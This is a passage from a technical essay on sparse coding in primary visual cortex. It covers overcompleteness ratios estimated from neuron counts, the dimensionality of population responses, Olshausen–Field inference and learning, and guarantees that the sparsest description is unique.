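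The same convention affects comparisons with models. Olshausen and Field's 192 dictionary elements had coefficients of either sign, so a population of ordinary neurons would need 384 cells to represent the same coefficients.

Each LGN neuron responds to one eye. Most sparse coding models receive a single photograph, and the two eyes see nearly the same scene, so one could count two LGN neurons per dimension. The ratio would then rise to 488 if every V1 neuron still had its own feature. But if half of V1 repeated for the right eye what the other half did for the left, $f$ would also halve, and the ratio would return to 244. The actual ratio lies between 244 and 488, because small differences between the two images signal depth and V1 neurons vary in how they combine input from the two eyes.

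The input to V1 carries information about colour and about change over time, which a grey photograph lacks. *Convergence of magno- and parvocellular pathways in layer 4B* (1996) describes the magnocellular stream as useful for analysing motion and the parvocellular stream as useful for shape and colour, with some mixing of the two inside V1. Hendry and Reid (2000) add a third group of LGN neurons, the koniocellular cells, some of which relay signals from short-wavelength cones. A comparison between V1 and a model of grey images would leave out the V1 neurons that respond best to colour, about a tenth of the total, which gives 220.

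Motion is harder to account for. Two neurons that prefer the same oriented pattern but opposite directions of movement represent the same feature in a photograph but different features in a film. A film also has more input dimensions than a photograph. If it takes five independent numbers to describe the recent activity of each LGN neuron, $d$ is 5 and the ratio falls to 49. Five is a rough figure, since $d$ depends on how long a stretch of time V1 describes and how quickly its input can change.

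In Hubel and Wiesel's cats, 70 of 303 cells were complex and so did not stand for one fixed pattern in a weighted sum. Leaving out the same share in the macaque gives 188, but this probably leaves out too few cells. Pospisil and Pillow tried to predict mouse V1 responses to natural images from the pixels, and on average a linear filter accounted for less than a quarter of the variation due to the image. Adding standard models of simple and complex cells helped only slightly. If only neurons that behave like linear filters count, most of the neurons in those recordings would be left out.

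If ten noisy neurons carry each signal so that their noise averages out, the ratio falls to 24. Neurons in mouse V1 do share signals widely. Pospisil and Pillow found that the ten strongest patterns of activity across the population had, on average, 7.7 times the signal-to-noise ratio (signal variance over noise variance) of a typical single neuron. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (2026) reports recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons from five mice shown gratings tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. Information about small changes in tilt grew with the number of neurons without levelling off. Tilt is a single number, so extra neurons can be useful even if they represent no new features. Neither result shows how many neurons share each signal, because real neurons overlap partially and do not form separate groups of ten.

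| Choice | Effect on the ratio | 244 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Count only excitatory neurons | Lowers | 183 |
| Count only output neurons, if these are half | Lowers | 122 |
| Merge ON and OFF pairs in the LGN and V1 | None | 244 |
| Treat the two eyes as one input | Raises, at most doubles | Up to 488 |
| Leave out neurons that prefer colour | Lowers | 220 |
| Allow five independent moments per LGN neuron | Lowers | 49 |
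| Leave out complex cells | Lowers | 188 |
| Assign ten neurons to each signal | Lowers | 24 |

Applying all the reductions gives an overcompleteness ratio of about 1.3, if the fractions are independent. Correcting only for the two eyes gives a ratio of up to 488. Both calculations start from the same anatomical count, and neither is absurd. The largest reductions come from the two least certain numbers, the five moments and the ten neurons per signal, so a better count of V1 neurons would hardly narrow the range.

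### Counts for the input layer

A narrower count avoids some of these choices by comparing one group of LGN neurons with the V1 layer it feeds. *Contrast response in a comprehensive network model of macaque V1* puts about 4,000 layer 4Cα neurons in each hypercolumn, three quarters of them excitatory. About 10 magnocellular LGN cells cover the corresponding part of the visual field. That makes 400 layer 4Cα neurons for each LGN cell, or 300 counting only the excitatory ones. Comparing all the V1 layers with the same 10 cells gave nearly 5,000 neurons for each LGN cell.

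Rentzeperis and colleagues quote different numbers for this layer, with about 30 LGN neurons sending axons to a hypercolumn of 3,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory neurons. That is about 133 V1 neurons per LGN neuron, or 100 if only excitatory neurons are counted. The V1 counts in the two estimates agree, but the LGN counts differ by a factor of three.

The likely reason is that magnocellular axons branch into neighbouring hypercolumns. An axon that reaches three hypercolumns is included in the count of 30 for each of them, so adding up hypercolumns would count the same LGN cell three times. If so, 400 is the better figure for the layer as a whole, while 30 is still useful as the number of inputs that one hypercolumn receives.

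Estimates for the parvocellular pathway range from about 30 to 240 input-layer neurons per LGN neuron. The upper end can't hold everywhere. At 5 degrees from the centre of gaze, the formula given earlier for parvocellular density implies about 250 parvocellular LGN neurons per hypercolumn. With 240 input-layer neurons for each, the input layer would need 60,000 neurons, but the whole hypercolumn has fewer than 50,000 in all its layers. The ratio at that position seems to be nearer the lower end, which means that the magnocellular pathway expands far more than the parvocellular one.

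Rentzeperis and colleagues warn that even their hundredfold expansion is a misleading measure of overcompleteness, because V1 neurons belong to different pools with different tasks, and they prefer a much smaller ratio. For patches of 256 pixels, their best method for selecting a code needed 500 dictionary elements, a ratio of about 2, to match the accuracy that the common absolute-value penalty reached with 5,000 at the same sparseness. The argument about pools is sensible, but pools alone would reduce a ratio of 100 to 2 only if there were 50 of equal size with no overlap. The modelling result also shows what ratio is enough for one task, and V1's ratio may be higher than that.

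Another complication is that most synapses in layer 4 do not come from the thalamus. In the cat, LGN axons provide only about 6% of the excitatory synapses in this layer. The share seems to be larger in the macaque. In *Major Feedforward Thalamic Input Into Layer 4C of Primary Visual Cortex*, Garcia-Marin, Kelly and Hawken (2019) estimated that the LGN supplies around 15% of the excitatory input in the magnocellular pathway and about 20% in the parvocellular pathway, roughly two and three times the accepted values.

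In the network model, each excitatory neuron in layer 4Cα receives between zero and six LGN inputs, about 200 inputs from excitatory neurons in the same layer, and about 50 from layer 6. So the activity of a V1 neuron depends heavily on its neighbours. These local connections could provide the interactions that sparse coding requires, but many other circuits have plentiful local connections too, so the small share of inputs from the LGN is only weak evidence for sparse coding. That small share also doesn't change the number of input dimensions, as long as nearly all the information about the image still arrives through the LGN.

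Garcia-Marin and colleagues also found cell densities up to 150% of the accepted values. If the density in layer 4Cα were 150% of the accepted value, a hypercolumn would have 6,000 neurons there and the ratio would be 600 instead of 400.

### Measuring the dimensions of V1 activity

Physiologists can also estimate how many dimensions the activity itself occupies. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of awake mice. The mice saw about 2,800 natural images, each twice.

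The response to one image is a list of 10,000 numbers, or a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. The responses to all the images form a cloud of points. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is widest, then the widest direction at right angles to that, and so on. The variance along each direction measures how much of the activity that direction accounts for. If all neurons did the same thing, one direction would have all the variance, and if they were unrelated and equally active, every direction would have the same amount.

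Noise spoils this simple procedure because it adds variance in every direction and makes the activity look higher-dimensional than the signal. The repeats solve most of the problem. Let $u_i(s)$ be the response to image $s$ along direction $i$ on the first showing, and $v_i(s)$ the response on the second, both with their averages over images subtracted. For $S$ images, the estimate of the signal variance is

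$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u_i(s)\,v_i(s).$$

In cross-validated principal component analysis (cvPCA), each factor is signal plus noise. The signal is the same in both showings, so it contributes its variance to the average. The noise in one showing is unrelated to the noise in the other, so their products tend to cancel.

Stringer and colleagues found that the variance along the $n$th direction was roughly proportional to $1/n$, so the tenth direction has about a tenth of the variance of the first. (Here $n$ is a position in the list of directions, not the number of input dimensions.) If this held exactly over 10,000 directions, the first ten would have 30% of the variance and the first hundred 53%, and it would take about 870 to reach 75%. The variance falls off gradually, with no cutoff beyond which further directions have none.

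The $1/n$ pattern in V1 survived when the experimenters removed the correlations between neighbouring pixels that give natural images a power law. This suggests that V1 does not simply inherit the pattern from the images.

Stringer and colleagues proposed that V1 spreads its activity over as many dimensions as it can while keeping the code smooth, so that similar images produce similar responses. They proved that a smooth code for stimuli with $D$ dimensions must have variances that eventually fall faster than $n^{-\alpha}$, where

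$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{2}{D}.$$

This limit is an exponent of 3 for a stimulus with one dimension and 1.25 for a stimulus with eight. Natural images have very many dimensions, so their limit is close to 1. According to the Simons Foundation's *Power Law Discovery May Explain Why You Can See the Forest*, with a slower fall, more and more of the code goes to tiny details and the big picture gets lost. The theory also predicts a steeper fall for simpler stimuli, and the experiments found one.

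### Later analyses and larger data sets

Pospisil and Pillow reanalyzed the seven original recordings of responses to natural images and reached a different conclusion about the shape of the curve. They argue that cvPCA removes noise from the variances but not from the directions. Because cvPCA estimates the directions from noisy data, they deviate slightly from the true ones, and the variance along them differs slightly from the variance along the true directions. When Pospisil and Pillow simulated data with a known power law, cvPCA gave exponents that were too low.

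Their alternative estimates the average of the variances, of their squares, of their cubes and so on, without estimating directions, and then fits a curve that would give all these averages. A single power law did not fit, but a curve with two slopes fitted well. In that curve, the variance falls with an exponent of about 0.5 over the first ten directions and about 1.2 after that. The cvPCA exponent had averaged 1.01.

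Whether this makes V1 higher- or lower-dimensional depends on the measure. One common measure, the participation ratio, is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $k$ when $k$ directions share the variance equally. Pospisil and Pillow found it to be 1.68 times what a $1/n$ law would give. An exact $1/n$ law over 10,000 directions has a participation ratio of about 58, so theirs would be just under 100. Yet the number of directions needed for 75% of the variance fell from 902 to 357. The two results are compatible because the first ten directions are more nearly equal than under the $1/n$ law, while the tail is thinner. They also report that the first ten directions hold about 30% of the variance, but this is no different from the $1/n$ law; only the division among the ten changes.

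The new analysis looks better than the old one, since it recovered the right exponent in simulations where cvPCA did not. But it depends on the chosen form of the curve, and a third form might fit as well as two straight pieces. If the exponent in the tail is 1.2, V1 is still smooth, but it is not at the limit that Stringer and colleagues' explanation requires for natural images. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise in the input and in the neurons could account for the shape without requiring smoothness. *Energy-information trade-off makes the cortical critical power law the optimal coding* (2024) proposes instead that V1 balances information against the energy that neural activity uses. However, it aims to explain an exponent at the limit, so it has the same difficulty as Stringer and colleagues' explanation if the true exponent is larger.

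Evidence from other species is broadly similar but less direct. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in macaque V1, from only 166 neurons. In humans, researchers have to use functional MRI, which measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found a power law over almost four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions, and *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals* found one over more than 1,000 dimensions in both humans and mice. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025) also found exponents near 1 in most human visual areas, but a power law fitted poorly in several others. A long tail of dimensions therefore seems to be a general property of visual cortex. However, the human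 data provide little information about the features of single neurons, and the human studies used methods related to the one that Pospisil and Pillow criticise.

### Why dimensions do not count dictionary elements

One could roughly estimate overcompleteness by dividing the number of dimensions in V1 by the number in its input. The mouse LGN has about 17,000 neurons on each side. (*Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* gives a similar total, since its 9,000 model cells make up about half of the mouse LGN.) At 28 V1 neurons per LGN neuron, the 10,000 recorded V1 neurons would correspond to about 360 LGN neurons. The recorded neurons' activity has something like 1,000 dimensions, so if each LGN neuron counts as one dimension, the code would be about 2.8 times overcomplete.

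This calculation fails for several reasons. The microscope records only some of the neurons in a patch of V1, so the patch receives input from more than 360 LGN neurons. The figure of 1,000 dimensions is also partly a result of the experiment's design. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, which reanalysed the same recordings in 2026, points out that the dimension was always comparable to the number of images: around 30 for a set of 32, and on the order of 1,000 for the set of 2,800. 2,800 points can't spread over more than 2,799 dimensions around their average, however many dimensions the neurons could use.

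The more basic problem is that the number of dimensions in the activity depends on whether the code is linear, not just on the number of neurons. If every V1 neuron computed a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, the activity would have at most $n$ dimensions, no matter how many neurons there were. In the earlier example with three arrows in the plane, the least-squares rule makes each coefficient a weighted sum of the input's two coordinates, so all the codes lie in a plane inside the three-dimensional space of coefficients. Under the absolute-value rule, the three arrows have the codes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, which do not fit in any plane through the origin. The activity then has three dimensions, although the dictionary and the inputs are the same.

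Other nonlinear responses also add dimensions. Suppose ten LGN neurons feed a group of V1 neurons, some of which respond to a single input and others to the product of two inputs or the square of one. There are 10 single inputs, 45 products of different inputs and 10 squares, so the activity can have 65 dimensions. The extra dimensions rearrange the information from the ten inputs, which may make some things easier to read out.

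The linear dimension, which cvPCA measures, differs from the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent quantities that vary. In *Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex*, Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings in which only the angle of the stimulus changed. The population activity traced a closed loop. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because a single angle gives the position on the loop, but a loop can twist through any number of linear dimensions. A smooth code can't have a higher intrinsic dimension than its input, so measuring the intrinsic dimension would not reveal an overcomplete dictionary either.

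High-dimensional activity is not evidence of a sparse code. Rotating the cloud of 10,000-dimensional points about its centre would make each new neuron's response a mixture of all the old ones. If only a few neurons responded to each image before the rotation, nearly all of them would respond afterwards. (Adding a constant to every response would keep the firing rates positive.) But the variances along the principal directions would not change, so every measure of dimension based on them would stay the same, and a $1/n$ curve would fit them equally well before and after.

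The recordings reflect this independence. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, a 2019 review, cites several studies that found V1 responses in mice and monkeys to be neither low-dimensional nor sparse, whereas the mouse study described earlier found sparse activity. To test sparse coding itself, experimenters would need to look for the interactions between neurons that Olshausen and Field predicted. The list of variances cannot be used for this because it does not include which neurons fired.

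## How does a sparse coding model choose among many descriptions of one image?

Olshausen and Field's model assigns a penalty to every possible description of an image and selects the one with the lowest penalty. The penalty increases with the error in the rebuilt image and with how widely activity is spread across coefficients. Overlapping dictionary elements therefore compete, and usually only some of them stay active. When a description is sparse enough, theorems guarantee that no other is as sparse, but they don't apply to most dictionaries learned from images.

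### The cost of a description

Olshausen and Field look for the coefficients that minimise an energy:

$$E = \frac12\sum_{p}\Big(x_p - \sum_i a_i\varphi_{i,p}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, added up over the pixels $p$. The second term charges for each coefficient according to a function $S$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much error is acceptable for a sparser code. (They leave out the ½ and divide each coefficient by a scale constant, which changes the numbers but not the method.)

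They tried $|a|$, $\log(1+a^2)$ and $-e^{-a^2}$ for $S$, and all three gave similar dictionaries. Each function grows more slowly than $a^2$, so for a given sum of squares, the penalty is lower when activity is concentrated in fewer coefficients. Under the logarithmic function, for example, two coefficients of 1 have a total penalty of 1.39, while a single coefficient of 1.41, which has the same sum of squares, has a penalty of 1.10.

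Minimizing the number of active elements directly would mean searching through combinations, and there are about 2.3 trillion ways to pick 7 elements from 200. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*, note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They describe the sum of absolute values as the closest convex substitute for the count. A program that keeps going downhill on a convex energy can't get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. The other two choices of $S$ lack this property.

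The energy also has a reading in terms of probability, which Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, credit to George Harpur. Suppose that an image is a weighted sum of dictionary elements plus Gaussian noise of variance $v$ in each pixel, and that the coefficients are independent, each with a probability density proportional to $e^{-|a|/s}$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of coefficients given the image satisfies

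$$-\log P(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{2v}\sum_p\Big(x_p - \sum_i a_i\varphi_{i,p}\Big)^2 + \frac1s\sum_i|a_i| + \text{constant}.$$

Multiplying by $v$ gives the energy with $S(a) = |a|$ and $\lambda = v/s$. The description with the lowest energy is then the most probable one, and noisier images require a larger $\lambda$, which makes the code sparser. Each choice of $S$ corresponds to a different prior distribution for the coefficients. The logarithmic $S$ corresponds to a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. A squared $S$ would correspond to a Gaussian and give the least-squares code again.

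### How one element suppresses another

To find the code for one image, the model holds the dictionary fixed and lets the coefficients move downhill on the energy:

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = b_i - \sum_j C_{ij}\,a_j - \lambda S'(a_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is the inner product of element $i$ with the image, and $C_{ij}$ is the inner product of elements $i$ and $j$. In a network, $b_i$ would be the feedforward input to unit $i$. The sum would be input from other active units in proportion to their overlap with unit $i$, inhibitory if the overlap is positive and excitatory if it is negative. The last term would be self-inhibition that pulls each unit towards zero. The first two terms together measure how well element $i$ matches the part of the image still missing from the reconstruction.

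If $S$ is the absolute value, its slope jumps at zero, so it is easier to use a threshold. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, define the soft threshold as

$$T_\theta(u) = \operatorname{sign}(u)\,\max(|u|-\theta,\,0),$$

which sets small values to zero and moves the rest towards zero by $\theta$. Each inference step adds a fraction $\eta$ of the remaining match to each coefficient and then applies the threshold:

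$$a \leftarrow T_{\eta\lambda}\big(a + \eta\,(b - Ca)\big)$$

Repeated steps are needed only because the elements overlap. If the elements were all at right angles to each other, thresholding the matches once would give the final code.

In a small example, images have two pixels and the dictionary has three elements, $\varphi_1 = (1, 0)$, $\varphi_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\varphi_3 = (0, 1)$. Element 2 overlaps with element 1 by 0.6 and with element 3 by 0.8. The image is $(1, 0)$, with $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\eta = 1/2$, so the threshold is 0.15 at each step.

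The matches are 1, 0.6 and 0. Starting from zero, the first step halves the matches and subtracts the threshold, which gives $(0.35, 0.15, 0)$. Elements 1 and 2 are both active because both resemble the image.

In the second step, element 2 starts with its match of 0.6. The activity of element 1 takes away 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21, and element 2's own activity takes away 0.15, which leaves 0.24. Adding half of that to the old coefficient of 0.15 gives 0.27, which the threshold reduces to 0.12. Element 1 has grown to 0.48, so it will suppress element 2 more strongly in the next step.

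| Step | Coefficient of element 1 | Coefficient of element 2 | Match left for element 2 after subtracting element 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Limit | 0.70 | 0 | 0.18 |

Element 2 can stay active in the long run only if the match left for it is more than $\lambda = 0.3$. After the third step that match is too small, and two steps later element 2 is silent. Element 3 never becomes active. Thresholding the original matches without any interaction would have given $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$, so the activity of element 1 silenced element 2.

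The final coefficient is 0.7 rather than 1 because the sparsity cost also shrinks active coefficients. The reconstruction is therefore 30% too weak, and its squared error is 9% of the image's sum of squares. Olshausen and Field accepted a similar mean squared error, 10% of the image variance.

In their main experiment, they used the logarithmic cost without a threshold. This cost is flat at zero, so it does not push small coefficients all the way to zero. Their codes therefore have a few large coefficients and many near zero, which is a looser kind of sparseness than having exact zeros.

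### Learning the dictionary

Learning goes downhill on the same energy, but now the coefficients stay fixed and the elements move. If $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, the change in element $i$ is

$$\Delta\varphi_i \propto \langle a_i\,(x - \hat x)\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over images. An element moves towards whatever was missing from the images in which it was active, and a silent element does not change. Olshausen and Field updated the dictionary after every 100 image patches, about 4,000 times in all.

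On its own, this rule would make the elements grow forever. In the two-pixel example, the missing part of the image is $(0.3, 0)$, which points along element 1, so learning makes element 1 longer. A longer element needs a smaller coefficient, which carries a smaller penalty. Doubling every element and halving every coefficient therefore lowers the energy without changing the reconstruction. Olshausen and Field prevented this growth by adjusting the length of each element to keep the variance of its coefficient constant.

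In tests on artificial images made from sparse pixels, sparse gratings and sparse overlapping wavelets, the rule recovered the components in each case. On natural images, learning raised the kurtosis of the coefficients, a measure of how peaked and heavy-tailed their distribution is, from 7 to 20. The starting value of 7 came from random elements, so some of the sparseness comes from the inference step alone and would appear with almost any dictionary.

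Principal component analysis, which uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, does not produce localised elements from the same kind of images. Its components for a natural image look the same as its components for noise with the same pairwise correlations. Features like those of simple cells therefore depend on image structure that pairwise correlations do not capture, such as lines and edges.

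Lewicki and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, derived a different learning rule by taking the probability model more seriously. If $\Phi$ is the matrix whose columns are the dictionary elements, the best dictionary should make the observed images as probable as possible, and the probability of an image includes all of its descriptions:

$$P(x \mid \Phi) = \int P(x \mid \Phi, a)\,P(a)\,da$$

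One can't usually calculate this integral exactly. Olshausen and Field in effect replaced it with its value at the single best code $\hat a$. According to Lewicki and Sejnowski, this tends to break down when there is little noise or the dictionary is highly overcomplete. They fitted a Gaussian around the best code instead:

$$\log P(x \mid \Phi) \approx \text{constant} + \log P(\hat a) - \frac{1}{2v}\,|x - \Phi\hat a|^2 - \frac12\log\det H$$

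$H$ measures how sharply the probability falls off around the best code. The new last term favours dictionaries for which many nearby codes also describe the image well. Lengthening the elements narrows the range of good codes, so this term keeps the elements from growing, and no separate adjustment is needed.

After some simplifications, which assume little noise and elements that are nearly at right angles, their rule is

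$$\Delta\Phi \propto -\Phi\,(z\,\hat a^{\mathsf T} + I), \qquad z_i = \frac{d\log P(\hat a_i)}{d\hat a_i}.$$

For coefficients with density proportional to $e^{-|a|}$, $z_i$ is minus the sign of $\hat a_i$. Learning can then stop when the absolute value of each coefficient has a mean of 1 and the sign of one coefficient multiplied by the value of any other has a mean of 0. The first condition fixes the lengths of the elements, and the second is a mild form of independence. This rule does not include the reconstruction error, whereas all the learning in Olshausen and Field's rule comes from that error.

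In two dimensions, the rule found the directions of three or four true elements, usually in fewer than 20 iterations, though it estimated their lengths less accurately. Lewicki and Sejnowski also trained 128 elements on stretches of speech 64 samples long. Coding the speech took 2.19 bits per sample with the learned dictionary, compared with 3.86 with a set of 128 sine and cosine waves. Both dictionaries were twice overcomplete, so the comparison shows an advantage of learning the elements but does not test whether having more of them helps.

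### Why the responses become nonlinear

As long as the same elements stay active with the same signs, the code is a simple function of the image. Let $A$ be the set of active elements and $\sigma_A$ the list of their signs. With the absolute-value cost, the active coefficients are

$$a_A = C_{AA}^{-1}\,(b_A - \lambda\,\sigma_A).$$

The matches $b_A$ are weighted sums of the pixels, so each coefficient is also a weighted sum of the pixels, minus a constant. When the image changes enough for an element to enter or leave the active set, a different matrix $C_{AA}$ applies, and every neuron that overlaps that element may change how it responds.

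If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the constant disappears. A complete code then becomes fully linear, because each image has only one exact description. An overcomplete code remains nonlinear, because different images still use different active sets. Lewicki and Sejnowski note that with no noise and the absolute-value cost, at most $n$ of the $m$ coefficients are nonzero. Minimizing the cost in effect selects a new complete dictionary for each image.

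The two-pixel example shows how this could mislead a physiologist. The image $(1, 0)$ gives the code $(0.7, 0, 0)$, and $(0, 1)$ gives $(0, 0, 0.7)$. Someone mapping neuron 2 with single spots would conclude that it has no receptive field. But showing both spots together gives $(0.06, 1.06, 0)$, with most of the activity in neuron 2, the element in between, as with the three arrows earlier. Spot mapping was much less misleading in Olshausen and Field's trained network.

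*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* proposes that such effects explain the weak nonlinearities of simple cells. This explanation is attractive because it needs no extra mechanism. A cell would look almost linear for small changes to one stimulus and show suppression when a stimulus recruits an overlapping neighbour. But other mechanisms also produce suppression. In divisive normalisation, for example, each neuron computes a linear match and then divides it by the pooled activity of its neighbours. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (Osindero, 2004) shows that this normalisation removes much of the remaining dependence between linear filters. So finding that one stimulus suppresses the response to another would not be enough to establish sparse coding. The suppression would also have to follow the overlap between elements as $C_{ij}$ requires.

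### Independent components and filter models

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that $n$ independent, non-Gaussian sources have been mixed linearly into $n$ measurements, and tries to recover the sources. A standard application is to separate several sounds recorded by the same number of microphones. With equal numbers and no noise, each source is a fixed weighted sum of the measurements, $a_i = w_i \cdot x$, where $w_i$ is a row of $W = \Phi^{-1}$. The probability of an input is

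$$p(x) = |\det W|\,\prod_i p_i(w_i \cdot x).$$

A complete sparse coding model without noise is the same model as independent component analysis (ICA). Each image has only one exact code, so the sparseness penalty $S$ does not affect inference. It affects only learning, where it specifies the expected distribution of each source. In this case, Lewicki and Sejnowski's learning rule is similar to a standard ICA rule.

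Teh, Welling and colleagues (2003), in *Energy-Based Models for Sparse Overcomplete Representations*, observe that one can extend ICA to more than $n$ features in two ways, which give very different models. One can keep the idea that independent sources add up to make the image. This is what sparse coding does, and it creates the problem of choosing among descriptions. The alternative is to keep the idea that each feature is a filter applied to the image, $u_i = w_i \cdot x$, and simply use more filters. The model then gives each image a probability through the filter outputs:

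$$p(x) = \frac1Z\,\exp\Big(-\sum_i E_i(w_i \cdot x)\Big)$$

Such a filter model involves no choice among descriptions, because each response depends only on the image and its own filter. Each response can be computed exactly with one multiplication per pixel. If the three elements of the two-pixel example were filters, the image $(1, 0)$ would give the responses $(1, 0.6, 0)$, and filter 1's response would not suppress filter 2's.

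The difficulty is now in learning instead of inference, because the constant $Z$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, has no simple formula when there are more than $n$ filters. Teh and colleagues avoid calculating $Z$. They start with real data, alter it through a few steps of random sampling based on the model, and then adjust the filters to make the real data more probable and the altered data less probable.

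The two models also differ in which quantities are independent. In sparse coding, the coefficients are independent before the image is known but dependent afterwards, because once one element accounts for the image, its neighbour is no longer needed. In the filter model, the outputs can't be independent across images. With the three filters above, the second output always equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the third, so most combinations of three outputs never occur. Teh and colleagues therefore think that sparse coding suits problems such as separating sounds, where the sources really are independent, but they see no reason to prefer it when the aim is just to find useful features.

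V1 could resemble either model. Osindero argues that filter responses should be more robust to neural noise because several neurons share each signal. He adds that they change only slightly when the image changes slightly, whereas in a highly overcomplete sparse code a small change can switch activity from one element to another, which he considers somewhat at odds with what physiologists see. But the filter code is less sparse, and neither model includes spikes or moving images, so he leaves the question open. That seems right, since direct filter responses are also linear, and the filter model needs an addition such as divisive normalisation to account for the suppression that sparse coding gets from inference.

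### When is the sparsest description unique?

If two descriptions of an image tie for sparsest, a preference for sparsity does not determine which neurons fire. For exact descriptions, whether ties can occur depends on the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of its elements that form a linearly dependent set.

Suppose an image has two different exact descriptions, each with at most $k$ active elements. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most $2k$ elements that adds up to zero, so $2k$ must be at least the spark. So if a description has fewer active elements than half the spark, no other description of the image is as sparse. In 100 dimensions, any 101 elements are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 101. A dictionary of random elements almost always reaches this maximum, and then any description with up to 50 active elements is the sparsest.

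The two-pixel dictionary has a spark of 3, so the guarantee covers only images that need one element. The image $(1, 1)$ needs two, and any two will do:

$$(1, 1) = \varphi_1 + \varphi_3 = 0.25\,\varphi_1 + 1.25\,\varphi_2 = 1.67\,\varphi_2 - 0.33\,\varphi_3$$

All three descriptions have the same number of active elements, but their sums of absolute values are 2, 1.5 and 2. The absolute-value penalty therefore selects the second description, which is why neurons 1 and 2 were active when both spots were on.

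It is usually impractical to find the spark of a large dictionary, because one would have to check a huge number of subsets. Bruckstein and colleagues give a weaker guarantee that is easy to check. The coherence $\mu$ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different elements of length 1. The spark is always at least $1 + 1/\mu$, so a description with $k$ active elements is the sparsest if

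$$k < \frac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right).$$

Under this condition, minimising the sum of absolute values also finds that description. So does a simple greedy method that adds one element at a time and then refits the coefficients. (Both results assume an exact reconstruction with no noise.)

An overcomplete dictionary can't have a coherence of zero, because at most $n$ directions can be at right angles to each other. The Welch bound gives the lowest possible value for $m$ elements in $n$ dimensions:

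$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}$$

For 200 elements in 100 dimensions, this is $\sqrt{1/199}$, or 0.071. The limit on $k$ is then (1 + 14.1)/2 = 7.55, so the guarantee covers at most 7 active elements. For 1,000 elements it covers at most 5.

| Elements in 100 dimensions | Lowest possible coherence | Most active elements under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.010 | 50 |
| 110 | 0.030 | 17 |
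| 200 | 0.071 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 5 |

Most of the loss comes from the first few extra elements. The larger dictionary still allows more combinations, with about 8.3 trillion ways to choose 5 elements from 1,000, compared with 2.3 trillion ways to choose 7 from 200. The figures of 5 and 7 are best cases, because the Welch bound is only a lower limit on coherence. As more elements crowd together, the bound levels off at 0.1, but the true coherence must approach 1.

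### Dictionaries with overlapping neighbours

A dictionary learned from images falls far short of these best cases because it tends to contain similar elements at neighbouring positions, angles and sizes. For example, two blurred bars with a Gaussian profile have an inner product of 0.78 if one is shifted sideways by one standard deviation of the profile. Coherence depends only on the most similar pair, so a single pair with an inner product of a third or more limits the guarantee to one active element. Mairal and colleagues say that, for this reason, the theory of sparse recovery does not apply to learned dictionaries. They warn that the codes may not be unique, but add that absolute-value methods can still remove noise from images reliably when elements are strongly correlated.

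A code can be unique even when it falls outside the guarantee, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Almost every dictionary has the largest possible spark, and tiny irregularities in the learned elements would normally make the sparsest exact code unique. But this uniqueness is of little use for real images. Suppose two elements have an inner product of 0.95 and the image is a copy of one of them. Using 0.95 of the other element instead leaves a squared error of just under 10%, which is about what Olshausen and Field accepted for their images. The model still has a code that minimizes its objective, but a little noise could change which of the two neurons fires. This sensitivity to noise seems a bigger problem for sparse coding as a theory of V1 than the possibility of exact ties.

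Results for typical cases are much more generous than the coherence guarantee, which has to hold for the worst arrangement of active elements. For random dictionaries, one can recover a code with $k$ active elements from $n$ measurements with high probability if

$$n \ge c\,k\log(m/k)$$

for some constant $c$. If $m$ and $n$ both grow fourfold, $k$ can grow fourfold too, whereas under the coherence guarantee it can only about double. However, random elements have no systematic neighbours, so this result is not much more applicable to learned image features.

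Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider data generated from a hidden dictionary with at most $k$ elements active at a time. They conclude that everyone who finds a sparse description of the data must end up with the same dictionary, apart from the arbitrary order and scale of its elements, if there is enough data and every set of $2k$ elements in the hidden dictionary is linearly independent.

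The reason is easiest to see for $k = 2$. Images made from elements 1 and 2 fill a plane, and images made from elements 1 and 3 fill another. Another dictionary that describes the same images with two elements each must reproduce both planes. The planes meet only along the direction of element 1, so that dictionary must also contain element 1.

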